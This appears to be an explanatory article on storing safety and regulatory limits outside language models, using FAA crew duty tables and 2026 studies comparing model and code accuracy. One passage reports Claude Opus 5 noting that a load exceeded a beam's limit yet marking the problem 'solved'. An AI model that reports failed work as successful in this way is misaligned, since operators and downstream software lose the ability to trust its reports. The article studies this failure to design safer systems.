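# Keeping regulatory limits and other critical parameters outside language models in safety-critical decision support

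## What does it mean to keep a safety limit outside the language model?

Some decision-support systems use a language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, to read questions and explain answers, while ordinary software stores and applies the limits that decide a case. A limit is a value that a case must not exceed or fall below, such as the longest time a pilot may stay on duty, the highest dose of a drug, or the largest loan a bank may make without a second approval. This approach suits fields where someone other than the model's developer is responsible for the limit, such as a regulator or a prescribing doctor.

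An airline planner in the United States might ask an assistant, "Can tonight's crew fly one more leg, to Denver?" The two pilots began duty at 17:30 and have two flights planned. A third would extend their duty to eleven and a half hours. eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, the online text of the federal rule as it stood in June 2026, sets the maximum duty by starting time and number of flights. For a start between 17:00 and 21:59, the maximum is 12 hours with two flights and 11 hours with three, so checking against the two-flight limit would wrongly allow the extra leg. The correct answer is no, unless the crew qualifies for an extension that the rule reserves for unforeseen circumstances.

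Four things go into that answer. The request is a sentence in everyday English that doesn't mention a duty limit. The case facts are the details of this crew's duty: two pilots, a 17:30 start, three flights and 11.5 hours. The limit is 11 hours, and the verdict is that 11.5 exceeds 11. A language model may turn a request such as "one more leg, to Denver" into a structured query, and it may put the verdict into a sentence that the planner can read, but it supplies neither the limit nor the verdict. The limit comes from a parameter store, a versioned record that the model cannot write to. The verdict comes from an evaluator, ordinary program code that compares the case facts with the limit. Crew records should supply the case facts, but the model has to pass on any that arrive only in the planner's own words.

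*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a similar division of work in an assistant for the control room of the Greek electricity grid. The language model selects tools, fills in their inputs and explains results, while other software does all the arithmetic and checks every constraint. The software that checks a limit doesn't need AI. For example, the *FTDT Calculator*, a duty-time tool from the US pilots' union ALPA, uses the hour the crew reported to look up the maximum flight time in a three-row table. It needs complete case facts, and it skips time-zone checks at any airport whose zone is missing from its data.

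The wording of a command can reveal little about whether it should be allowed. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026), a preprint on industrial controllers, tested several models on 50 commands, including some matched pairs that differ in the state of the machine. Given only the text, one model denied every command and scored 33 out of 50, while a smaller one allowed every command and scored 17. Neither got any pair right, and the paired score changed only when the machine's state was added.

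### Names for the approach

The approach has no single accepted name. Mylonas and colleagues write of a "separation between reasoning and computation" and of runtime governance. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) recommends policy enforcement "architecturally separated from model reasoning", by analogy with privilege separation in computer security, where one component does the work and another controls what it may access. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), a study of bank decisions, mechanical enforcement includes code that escalates any case above $1 million with a risk score above 0.7 before the model runs. *NOMOS* (2026) uses "tool-call gates" for checks that a program compiles from a written policy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses "deterministic guardrails", under which a rejection by code overrides an approval by a model, never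 the reverse. Other labels include deterministic control, "a deterministic skeleton around stochastic steps" in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), and "deterministically encapsulated generative models" in *Grounded Inference* (2026). *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses "Pretty Please" policy for the opposite practice, in which a rule exists only as an instruction in the prompt.

These papers are nearly all preprints from single teams, and their labels overlap but don't mean exactly the same thing. A gate blocks an action, while a system that separates computation may move the arithmetic out of the model without blocking anything. Only some of the designs involve a limit set by an outside body.

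### How a language model comes to write a number

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model takes all the text so far and computes a raw score z for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

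p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the temperature T controls how far probability spreads beyond the top-scoring tokens. A decoder then picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

When an assistant writes "the limit is 11 hours", the "11" is a token that scored well given the preceding words. The model does not look up the figure in Table B. A developer can make the right figure more probable by pasting the table into the prompt, because the scores then depend on that text too, but the model still predicts the figure.

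In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that for any computable language model, there is some computable function that the model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. A function here is a rule that assigns one correct answer to each question. The proof lists the states that training could leave the model in and constructs a function that disagrees with every one of them somewhere. This supports outside limits less than the title suggests, because the function is built specifically to make the model fail. Table B has 70 cells, and nothing in the theorem stops a model from learning all of them. The theorem would also apply to the evaluator if it were used to answer every possible question, but it answers only one. A more modest but stronger reason to keep the limit outside the model is that the planner cannot tell, from the sentence in front of her, whether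 this particular "11" matches the cell.

The random draw explains why the same question can get different answers. Hydari and Iqbal add that in a system with tools, one changed token can become a different query or action. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the decoder always takes the top token, does not remove all the variation. Computers round off when they add numbers of very different size, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to the way servers group requests. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size changes with the load, which can change the order of addition. In the company's own test, which *GYROval* (2026) summarises, 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced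 80 different completions. With software that removes the dependence on batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

Developers can therefore make the model's output repeatable, with some loss of speed, but that would not make the number right. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of numerical variation has a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that gives a wrong limit a probability close to 1 will repeat the error almost every time. "Deterministic" here means only that identical inputs and configuration produce identical outputs, as Mylonas and colleagues explain. An evaluator loaded with a superseded table is still deterministic, but it applies the wrong limit. Its advantage is that an auditor can read the code and the stored value and see in advance which number it will use.

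### Advice and automatic control

In decision support, the system advises and a person with authority acts on the advice or rejects it, whereas in automatic control the output goes straight to a machine or an account. The planner's assistant is decision support because she still has to assign the crew. The Greek grid assistant is too, because although its model may propose an action that changes something, the software holds it until the operator approves it.

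*Grounded Inference* argues that the human user absorbs the risk of a bad answer in a conversation, while an automatic pipeline has nobody to do this. Its example is a model that tells a novice it is simple to spread polyurethane over 1,500 square feet of hardwood floor all at once. The argument holds where a person can notice that an answer seems wrong. Odd flooring advice may make a reader hesitate, but limits of 11 hours and 12 hours look equally plausible, so a planner who has not memorized the table is a weak check on either. Human approval therefore does not replace getting the limit from its source.

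### Who sets the values

An owner-governed parameter is a value that decides cases and that only the parameter owner, a named person or body outside the model, may set or change. It is different from a model's weights, the learned numbers that are usually called "parameters" in machine learning. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, keeps its thresholds in configuration that the deployer controls, separate from the weights. The deployer can then revise a rule without retraining the model, or replace the model and keep the rules.

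| Who sets the value | Example |
|---|---|
| Law or regulator | The 11-hour maximum duty period for a 17:30 start with three flights |
| Manufacturer | The maximum take-off weight in an aircraft's flight manual |
| Institution | The loan size above which a bank requires a senior reviewer |
| Professional, for one person | The daily dose ceiling a doctor sets for a patient with weak kidneys |
| Nobody (a measured case fact) | The patient's weight |

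The patient's weight, in the last row, is a measurement rather than an owner-governed parameter. Nobody has the authority to decide what it is, although a nurse can correct a weight that a colleague recorded wrongly.

A legal limit, by contrast, includes a decision about how much risk to accept. When the US aviation regulator, the FAA, issued its crew duty rule in December 2011, it described its task as "establishing the acceptable level of fatigue-related risk" and balancing that risk against the cost to airlines. It estimated the cost over ten years at $390 million and the benefits, in its base case, at $376 million. It still judged the rule justified, partly because the base case left out health benefits and assumed no catastrophic accident on a large airliner. A model could not work out the 11-hour limit from knowledge of sleep and fatigue alone, because the limit also depends on the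 regulator's decision about risk.

A single case often involves several owners. The Cessna 172S handbook, which *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) lists among its references for testing models on cockpit emergencies, is both the manufacturer's operating handbook and an FAA-approved flight manual. Under the UK CAA's *ORO.FTL.205 Flight duty period (FDP)*, the law fixes the table of maximum duty periods and the airline defines the reporting times. The aircraft's commander, following the airline's procedures, shortens the duty or lengthens the rest when special circumstances could cause severe fatigue. The reporting time the airline defines is an owner-governed parameter, while the time a pilot actually arrived is a case fact.

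A customer whose request is refused needs to know whether the rule comes from the law or from the bank, because a bank may be able to waive its own rule but cannot waive a statute. An assistant that reports only "not permitted" leaves this out. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), for example, tested models against the conduct manual of an invented bank, and several rules in that manual are stricter than the law they paraphrase. A "violation" in its results is therefore a breach of the manual and may not break any law.

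### Generating, revising and choosing a limit

A model might generate a limit by writing a value that no owner supplied. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) deliberately has a model do something similar. The model proposes how much to drain from a tank in a water treatment plant and for how long, but it receives the alarm thresholds as text in its prompt. A fairly simple way to prevent a model from generating limits is to give its output no field that the evaluator would read as a limit.

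Revising a limit means changing a value that already exists. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) asked several models to repair inconsistent safety rules and warns that thresholds can shift and bounds can tighten without valid grounds. It recommends checking again after any large shift, even if the model's explanation seems convincing. Keeping limits in a parameter store that the model cannot write to prevents revision, because the model's output cannot change the stored values.

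Keeping the model from choosing the limit is harder. Even when it doesn't supply or change any number, the model influences which of several genuine limits the evaluator applies. Which limit governs a case is a question of applicability, and the planner's request has several possible answers. A query with three flights and two pilots returns 11 hours. If the query gives two flights instead, the store returns 12. If it gives three pilots, the store returns 13, 14 or 15, depending on the quality of the onboard rest facility. If it marks the circumstances as unforeseen before take-off, the 11 hours can increase to 13. A query that names the British rule uses a different table.

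Even when limits are stored outside the model, the model still affects which one is applied. To turn a sentence into a query, it has to fill in the number of flights, the crew and the rule set, and those entries select the limit. If an entry is wrong, the store can return a real limit that doesn't fit the case, and checking that the figure came from the store won't catch the error. *SafeRun* (2026), a system for planning running training, divides the work into soft interpretation by the model and hard enforcement by a solver. If the model selects the wrong limit during interpretation, the solver will enforce it even when the solver is working correctly.

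Designers can leave the model less to decide by taking the number of pilots and flights from crew records instead of from the conversation. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes another way to do this, in a hazard analysis tool. Ordinary code lists every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot with a hazard or a justification for "not applicable". The model can no longer skip a combination silently, but it still decides when to write "not applicable". Records cannot settle some questions of applicability. Someone has to judge whether tonight's delay was unforeseen, for example, and the FAA rule leaves the extension that depends on that judgement to the pilot in command and the airline.

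## How reliable are language models at applying limits themselves?

A direct test is to give a language model and a program the same written rules and case facts, then compare their answers. An early example, *TaxCalcBench* (2025), gave the leading models of July 2025 every input needed for a personal income tax return and checked their figures against a conventional tax engine. The models consistently misused the tax tables, made calculation errors and got eligibility wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the comparisons from 2026 are less one-sided.

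### Clinical guidelines

Many clinical guidelines work like a decision tree, in which each answer about the patient leads to another question or to a treatment. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, a preprint from October, describe a system called MedDEx that lets code follow the tree. It handles a case in three steps:

1. The model reads the patient's record and fills in a form. For each condition in the guideline it picks from a fixed set of values. If the guideline needs something calculated, such as a cancer stage, the model extracts only the raw evidence, such as the size of the tumour.
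2. A rule executor, which is ordinary code, calculates the stage and follows the tree from its entry point to an end point, where it finds one or more permitted decisions.
3. The model writes the treatment plan, using the record, the completed form and the guideline text for the permitted decisions.

The team compared MedDEx with six methods in which the model follows the guideline itself, ranging from a single prompt to groups of model "specialists" that discuss the case. All received the same guideline content. The main test was MEGA-CDP, a benchmark of 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines. With Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, MedDEx agreed with the guideline's conclusion in 96.29% of cases, while the best of the other methods reached 83.71% and a single prompt reached 83.17%. With Llama-3.1-8B the gap was wider, at 92.24% against 74.97%.

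MedDEx's gain almost disappeared on MedGUIDE, a set of 7,747 multiple-choice questions. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 69.70%, and the best alternative scored 69.36%. Lu and colleagues explain that several answers may still be possible when the code reaches its end point, and the model must then choose between them. The code can therefore improve only the part of the decision that the tree settles.

MedDEx made fewer model calls than the more elaborate methods. It averaged 2.0 calls per MedGUIDE case and 2.3 per MEGA-CDP case, while MedAgents, one of the discussion methods, averaged 20.7 and 20.5. But a single prompt needs only one call, and it scored 68.77% on MedGUIDE, less than one percentage point below MedDEx.

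MEGA-CDP's design favours the code. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, used GPT-5.2 to turn each guideline into a tree, list every path through it and write an invented patient for each path. The correct answer is the one at the end of the path, and MedDEx's executor runs code compiled from the same trees. A score of 96.29% therefore shows that a small model can fill in the form well enough for the code to find the intended path, but not that the tree represents the guideline correctly or that the advice would suit a real patient.

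### What the code needs from the model

Lu and colleagues also tested MedDEx with parts removed, keeping the rule executor the same throughout. They used LungCURE, a set of 1,000 real lung cancer records, where the reference is the treating clinician's written plan. On the English records with Qwen2.5-7B, the full system chose the same treatment scenario as the clinician in 67.0% of cases. Agreement fell to 65.3% without the code that calculates the stage, to 54.5% when the team also removed a separate model call that collects evidence for staging, and to 24.7% when they also replaced the form with a free-text description of the patient.

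Another experiment varied the form and the stage calculation separately and scored how well the final plan agreed with the clinician's. With a free-text description and a stage chosen by the model, the score was 46.2. Calculating only the stage in code raised the score to 48.9, while replacing only the free text with the form raised it to 55.9. Both changes together raised it to 57.6. Most of the improvement came from the form, which required the model to give definite values, and less came from calculating the stage in code.

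Even the full system got the exact stage right in only 26.9% of the English records. A cancer stage combines the size and reach of the tumour, the lymph nodes involved and any spread to other organs, so one misread detail makes the stage wrong. Models do better on simpler documents. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), three models running on local machines each converted all 30 written test reports into the correct fields.

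In the paper's closest comparison of rule-following, the model and the code each received the same completed form and the correct stage, and each had to pick one of nine treatment scenarios. The code's choice matched the clinician's plan in 79.9% of cases, and the model's matched in 38.3% when it was given only a list of the scenarios. Adding the guideline's entry rules word for word raised the model's agreement to 59.5%, but asking it to reason step by step didn't help (58.3%), and adding nine worked examples lowered agreement to 35.4%.

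Nearly all of the difference came from patients whose cancer had spread. For them, the code scored 86.8% and the model with the entry rules scored 49.1%. For the other patients, the figures were 73.5% and 69.2%. Five of the nine scenarios concern cancer that has spread, and the code checks them in a fixed order, which may be why the model did worse on them. Some of the code's disagreements may be cases where a clinician had good reason to depart from the guideline.

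### Exceptions to exceptions

Legal rules often contain exceptions that have their own exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026), a working paper from July, tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 225 cases under rules of this general kind, although not every model took every test. Two sets of cases concern real UK immigration requirements, one an invented law on spacecraft crews, and one an insurance policy modelled on London market wording. The models received the full text of the rule and the applicant's details as labelled values, and had to answer whether the applicant was eligible.

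The spacecraft law requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age. If A means having the hours and the licence, B being 60 or over, C an orbital mission and D at least 1,000 hours, an applicant meets the requirement when

A or (B and not C) or D

is true. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant on all three attempts, apparently because they treated the exemption for experience as if it depended on age. GPT-5.4 was right all three times.

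| Model | Wrong verdicts, March 2026 | Wrong verdicts, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 17 of 68 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 68 | 1 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 68 | 8 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 68 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0 of 68 |

The errors were specific to deeply nested rules. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all answered all 43 cases correctly on the English-language requirement for UK citizenship, which has several alternative routes but no deep nesting. The errors were also consistent at the time. In March the team gave Opus 4.6 the seven cases it had failed, ten times each, and it failed all 70 attempts, so a majority vote would not have helped. A prompt telling the model to consider each exemption independently cut its wrongful rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

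All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which develops the rule engine in the comparison and is piloting it for UK immigration cases. The engine's perfect score on the 225 cases is not evidence of its accuracy, because it runs the same formal rules that define the correct answers. The team also wrote some of the harder spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed. In its favour, it published the test cases and corrected its mistakes. One earlier version reported a score of 27% for GPT-5.3 on a set of insurance cases. The true figure was 64%, but the test software had cut off some replies before the answer.

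Simpson and colleagues also used LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks designed by other researchers. A model extracted the facts and the engine applied the rule. The combination was right in 94.8% of 949 cases and did significantly better overall than each of three models working alone. But on the six tasks the team picked at random, its lead over Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 was small enough to be due to chance. Its large lead over GPT-5.4 came mostly from the prompt format. On one task, removing the worked examples from the prompt raised GPT-5.4's score from 53.9% to 92.9%.

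### When code makes decisions worse

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, a paper from September, found that code can also lower accuracy. Their system retrieves the relevant policy, asks a small Gemma model for a decision and checks the citations and the audit record. A further component, the deterministic controller, can replace the model's decision. Across 600 tasks, adding the controller raised accuracy from 53.8% to 61.2%, but the effect varied widely between the four types of task:

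| Type of task | Without the controller | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100% |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Answering questions about policy | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% |

The perfect score on conflicts overstates the controller's ability, because the correct answer to all 150 of those tasks was "needs review" and the controller has a strong built-in tendency to send conflicts for review. A program that always answered "needs review" would also have scored 100% on them. On the other 450 tasks, the controller lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. Over the whole set, it corrected 181 wrong decisions and made 137 right ones wrong.

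MedDEx's code works from a completed form and a tree written for one guideline. The controller in Policy-as-Skill is general-purpose and works from whatever policy statements the system retrieved and the task's context. Those inputs are enough to apply a policy that a conflict must go to a person, but they are a poor basis for classifying risk, which takes some interpretation. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend using code for explicit prohibitions, missing mandatory evidence and required escalation, and leaving ambiguous classifications to the model and human reviewers. On this view, code would suit a duty-time table or a bank's rule that sends every case above a set loan size and risk score to a reviewer.

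The study used synthetic policies, relied on a single expert for the correct answers, and tested the controller on the same 600 tasks the team had used while developing it. Reusing tasks would normally make a system look better, so the losses on risk classification are still informative.

### Do stronger models close the gap?

Lu and colleagues used models of 7 to 8 billion weights, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026. Perhaps a stronger model would follow the guideline correctly by itself.

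Using a larger model helps less than one might expect on MEGA-CDP. Chen and colleagues gave 16 models the guideline and the case and asked for a decision. GPT-5.4 got 63.06% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.14%, only slightly more than Qwen3-8B at 60.94%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 75.38%. These figures are not directly comparable with MedDEx's 96.29%, which uses a different measure. The scoring method may also be lowering all the scores, since models of such different sizes performed so similarly.

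Other tests show a clearer benefit. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tested models on applying 40 rules for which code gives the correct answer. On its scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 means the model ranks every case that meets the rule above every case that doesn't. GPT-5.6 scored 0.93, and the best of the smaller models scored 0.86. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* compared a frontier model with a network that stores each party's private exceptions to a shared rule as separate edits. In a pilot with six calls to the model, the model got 347 of 360 cases close to the boundary right, and the network got 348.

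The most detailed test of recent models comes from engineering. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some designs were impossible because the load would collapse the beam or the speed would burst the disk. The models had to calculate the limit from the design and then decline the part of the problem that had no valid answer. In separate questions, the researchers asked only for the limit.

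| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Limits calculated precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
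| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 | 9 of 10 |

The results of the top three models support the objection. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. The 70 designs include a further set with very small violations, some only 0.01% over the limit. None of the three models rejected a valid design.

The lower rows show that a model can identify the limit and still accept a design that violates it. Gemini 4 Argon is a partial exception, since 15 of its 17 missed beams were calls that returned no answer. In one case, the load factor was 2.211 and the beam collapsed at about 1.701. Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit, but still gave an answer and marked the problem "solved". Software that reads only the "solved" label would pass the design on. The original wording left one assumption about the beam unstated, and most of the impossible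 beams were solvable under a different assumption. But when the researchers stated the assumption and declared the figures exact, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20.

The form of the question made a large difference. On 40 new impossible designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 when it had to give a full answer, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed was possible. Giving it a Python tool made no detectable difference. In 22 of the 28 impossible designs it accepted with the tool, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed. A calculator that the model can consult is therefore a weaker safeguard than an evaluator whose verdict the model cannot override.

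Yang and Wang also gave the models a reference sheet with the limit and a statement that the load or speed was above or below it. Across three models, this raised rejections to 79 of 80 in one answer format and 80 of 80 in another. Because the comparison was already on the sheet, the models may have just followed the word "above". A model has roughly the same job when an evaluator supplies the verdict. One model, GPT-6-Luna, still rejected at least half of the valid disks.

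The objection is partly right. The best models of late 2026 can match code on some well-defined limits, but results depend on the model and how the question is asked, and a model that scores well at calculating a limit may still fail to enforce it. A better model also can't supply a missing fact about the case, such as the current state of a machine. Stronger models may improve the code too, because they can help write the rules. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, drafted the code for MedDEx. However, *DeonticBench* (2026) found that many models write rule programs that run but give wrong answers, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that leading models are better at judging single cases than at listing everything a rule allows.

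### If accuracy were equal

Even a model that applied every limit as accurately as code would have no authority to set one. If the FAA changed the 11-hour limit in the Denver example to ten and a half hours, the model would be wrong until someone gave it the new figure. This is a reason to keep the limit outside the model, but it doesn't determine whether the model or code should do the comparison. The FAA still sets the limit if the model reads the current table in its prompt and compares correctly.

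Repeatability is a better reason for leaving the comparison to code. Claude Opus 4.6 made seven errors on the spacecraft cases in March and one in April, under the same name and with the same prompt. Most of the applicants it wrongly rejected in March would have passed a month later, although the law had not changed. Nobody announced the improvement, and an organisation that had tested the model in March would have been running something different in April. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.3 between the two rounds, so Simpson and colleagues couldn't retest it.

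A model can also give identical answers while stating different rules. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, a model answered the test cases the same way in two calls with the same input, but the rules it stated disagreed on 450 other possible cases. A reviewer who relied on the stated rules would have approved two different policies.

An organisation can avoid silent updates by running an open model on its own machines, as Lu and colleagues did. The model's errors would then remain until the organisation replaced it, and the three models that did best in Yang and Wang's test all run on their developers' servers.

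Code also makes it easier to change one limit without disturbing the others. If the FAA amended one cell of Table B, a tester could check the evaluator just below, at and just above the new value, then confirm that its verdicts for the other 69 cells had not changed. Such checks can also cover far more cases. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, a search program added one party's exception to the shared rule without changing any of the 248,832 decisions belonging to the other parties.

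Changing a number in a prompt takes no more effort, but the effects are harder to contain. The revised prompt that reduced Opus 4.6's wrongful rejections on the spacecraft cases also caused 20 wrongful approvals elsewhere in the same test. That revision changed the general instructions, and changing a figure in a table would probably do less damage, but the organisation would still have to rerun all its test cases to find out.

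## How does a limit reach the decision without passing through the model?

A developer can put a limit in any of five places: the prompt, the model's training, text that a search retrieves, an argument that the model fills in when it calls a tool, or a parameter store that only the evaluator reads. The model can misstate or replace the value in every place except the store.

The US duty rules contain a limit simple enough to follow all the way to a verdict. Besides the duty limits in Table B, they restrict flight time, which leaves out the preparation and waiting that count as duty. For crews with the minimum number of pilots that the aircraft requires, CustomsMobile's *Table A to Part 117* (2012), an unofficial copy of the federal text last checked in June 2026, gives these limits:

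| Time the crew must report | Maximum flight time |
|---|---|
| 00:00 to 04:59 | 8 hours |
| 05:00 to 19:59 | 9 hours |
| 20:00 to 23:59 | 8 hours |

Suppose an airline tells a two-pilot crew to report at 04:30 for 8 hours and 40 minutes of flying. The limit is 8 hours, so the plan exceeds it by 40 minutes. If the crew reported at 05:00, the limit would be 9 hours and the plan would pass.

### Five places for the same limit

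| Where the 8-hour limit sits | Can the model misstate or replace it? |
|---|---|
| The model's training | Yes. The model writes the number from what it has learned. |
| The prompt | Yes. The model can use the wrong row or disregard the right one. |
| Retrieved text | Yes. The search can also return the wrong text. |
| A tool argument that the model fills in | Yes. The code compares the plan with whatever number the model wrote. |
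| A store that only the evaluator reads | No, but the model can affect which limit applies and can misquote it afterwards. |

A model that learned the rule in training might answer "9 hours", since that is the limit for most of the day, and its answer would have no date or version.

With the table in the prompt, the airline can replace the value when the rule changes. But the model can still pick the wrong row, or state the right limit and then accept a plan that breaks it, as some models did with Yang and Wang's beams.

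Retrieval software searches a library of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. This keeps the text as current as the library and lets the planner open the source. But the search may return a passage about a different limit. For example, Table B on eCFR sets a 10-hour duty limit for a 04:30 start with up to four flights. A model that mistook this for the flight-time limit would approve the 04:30 plan.

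When the model supplies the limit as a tool argument, the limit still passes through the model, but this is easy to mistake for real separation. Suppose the model calls the evaluator with 520 minutes of flying and a limit of 540. The code correctly finds that 520 is below 540 and approves the plan. The log shows that ordinary software completed the check, although the model supplied the limit. To notice this, an auditor has to look at where each input came from as well as whether the check ran.

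When the evaluator reads the limit directly from storage, it compares 520 with 480 regardless of what the model has written. The developer may still paste Table A into the prompt so that the model can answer general questions about the rules. That copy does not affect the verdict as long as the evaluator never uses it.

The Greek grid assistant that Mylonas and colleagues built keeps its voltage limits outside the language model. When an operator asks about the state of the grid at a certain hour, the language model passes that hour to a simulation tool. The acceptable range, 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal voltage, is stored in the network model, and the simulation counts violations of that range.

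### From the request to the verdict

A planner might ask, "Can the 04:30 crew take the Seattle flights tomorrow? It's 8:40 in the air." With the limit in a store, the system would handle the request in five steps:

1. The model turns the request into typed case facts, each with a name, a unit and a permitted form, or into the identifiers needed to find them. Here it might return a crew number, tomorrow's date and the kind of check. Code rejects anything that doesn't fit the form, such as an impossible date.
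2. The software takes the facts from systems of record where these exist. The crew system supplies two pilots, a required report time of 04:30 and 520 minutes of planned flying. If the planner's "8:40" disagrees with the schedule, the software can ask her which is right.
3. A resolver, which is ordinary code, picks the limit by jurisdiction, date and version. It selects the US rule for passenger flights, takes the version in force on the day of the flight, and finds the row for 04:30. The result is 480 minutes.
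4. The evaluator compares 520 with 480 and returns "rejected, 40 minutes over".
5. The model explains the verdict to the planner. It may suggest a later report time, but a changed plan has to go through the same steps again.

The check on the model's output in step 1 can also make the system more repeatable. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher, Dhage, repeatedly ran language model agents on regulated tasks. Restricting the order of steps, forcing the choice of tool and checking the final output had mixed effects. When Dhage added a check of the agent's structured plan before any tool ran, the remaining variation disappeared in most configurations.

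A short formula describes the verdict:

D = E(θ, x)

D is the verdict, E is the evaluator, θ (theta) is the applicable limit and x is the set of validated case facts. In the example, θ is 480 minutes and x includes 520 minutes of flying. The resolver R finds θ by using the case facts to search the parameter store P, so θ = R(P, x). Putting the two together gives

D = E(R(P, x), x)

The model's text doesn't appear in this formula. It can change D only by changing x, so two replies that lead to the same x always give the same verdict, even if their wording differs.

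However, the case facts both select the limit and are compared with it. If x contained a report time of 05:00 instead of 04:30, the resolver would return 540 minutes and the evaluator would approve the plan. The report time should therefore come from the crew system, not from the planner's memory or the pilot's actual arrival, because the FAA rule defines it as the time the airline requires the pilot to report.

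The formula also assumes that θ stays the same until its owner changes it. *AI-Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation in the Compliance Technology Field* (Zhong, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which software changes it instead. A bank's software sends new customers above a threshold risk score to a human reviewer. When false alarms rise to 3.1% during a busy period, the software lowers the threshold from 0.88 to 0.84, so people review more of the cases. The change may be sensible, but θ now depends on the workload. It would remain an owner-governed parameter only if the bank had approved the formula for adjusting it and its permitted range.

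### What the resolver has to know

The resolver needs several facts before it can use even a three-row table. Part 117 applies to passenger flights. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that cargo pilots went to court to be included when the rule came out. An airline may choose to run certain other flights under Part 117. The resolver's inputs must therefore include the type of flight and, for some flights, whether the airline has made that choice.

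The report time also depends on where the crew is acclimated, because Table A uses acclimated time. A pilot becomes acclimated to a region after 72 hours there or after 36 consecutive hours free from duty. For a crew that had just arrived in New York from London, 04:30 in New York could count as 09:30, which is in the 9-hour row.

An airline may exceed a limit in Part 117 if the FAA approves its fatigue management system as at least as safe as the limit. The approved value belongs in the parameter store as a separate entry for that airline, with a record of the approval. The limit should not change just because the model's output mentions an approval.

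Table A covers only the minimum crew. The flight-time limit is 13 hours with three pilots and 17 with four, and CustomsMobile's *§ 117.11* still showed the same figures in December 2025. ALPA's documentation for its duty-time calculator instead takes the flight-time limits for larger crews from Table C, which sets duty limits of 13 to 19 hours. If the calculator works as documented, it could accept 18 hours of flying by four pilots, an hour more than the rule allows. The mistake doesn't involve a language model, and preventing it requires storing each limit with the name of the quantity it restricts.

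The stored limit also needs a direction. Zhong uses a threshold of 0.90 in two examples from bank account opening. In one, a match confidence below 0.90 sends the case to a person, while in the other, a similarity score below 0.90 leads to automatic approval. Both rules may be right because the two scores measure different things, but if the store held only "0.90", the evaluator could not determine what to do with a score below it.

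A case usually falls under more than one limit. The 04:30 crew has a flight-time limit of 8 hours and a duty limit of 10 hours, and eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* allows each pilot 100 hours of flying in any 672 consecutive hours (28 days). Moving the report to 05:00 would fix the Table A violation, but if one pilot had already flown 92 hours in that period, the trip would bring the total to 100 hours and 40 minutes, and the plan would still fail. The resolver must return every limit that applies, and the evaluator should approve the plan only if it meets all of them.

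Limits from different owners may also conflict. Zhong proposes a fixed order for compliance work, in which a legal rejection overrides a risk block, which in turn overrides a business approval. A model's risk score can influence the lower levels but cannot override a legal rule. Zhong reports no measurements of how well this works.

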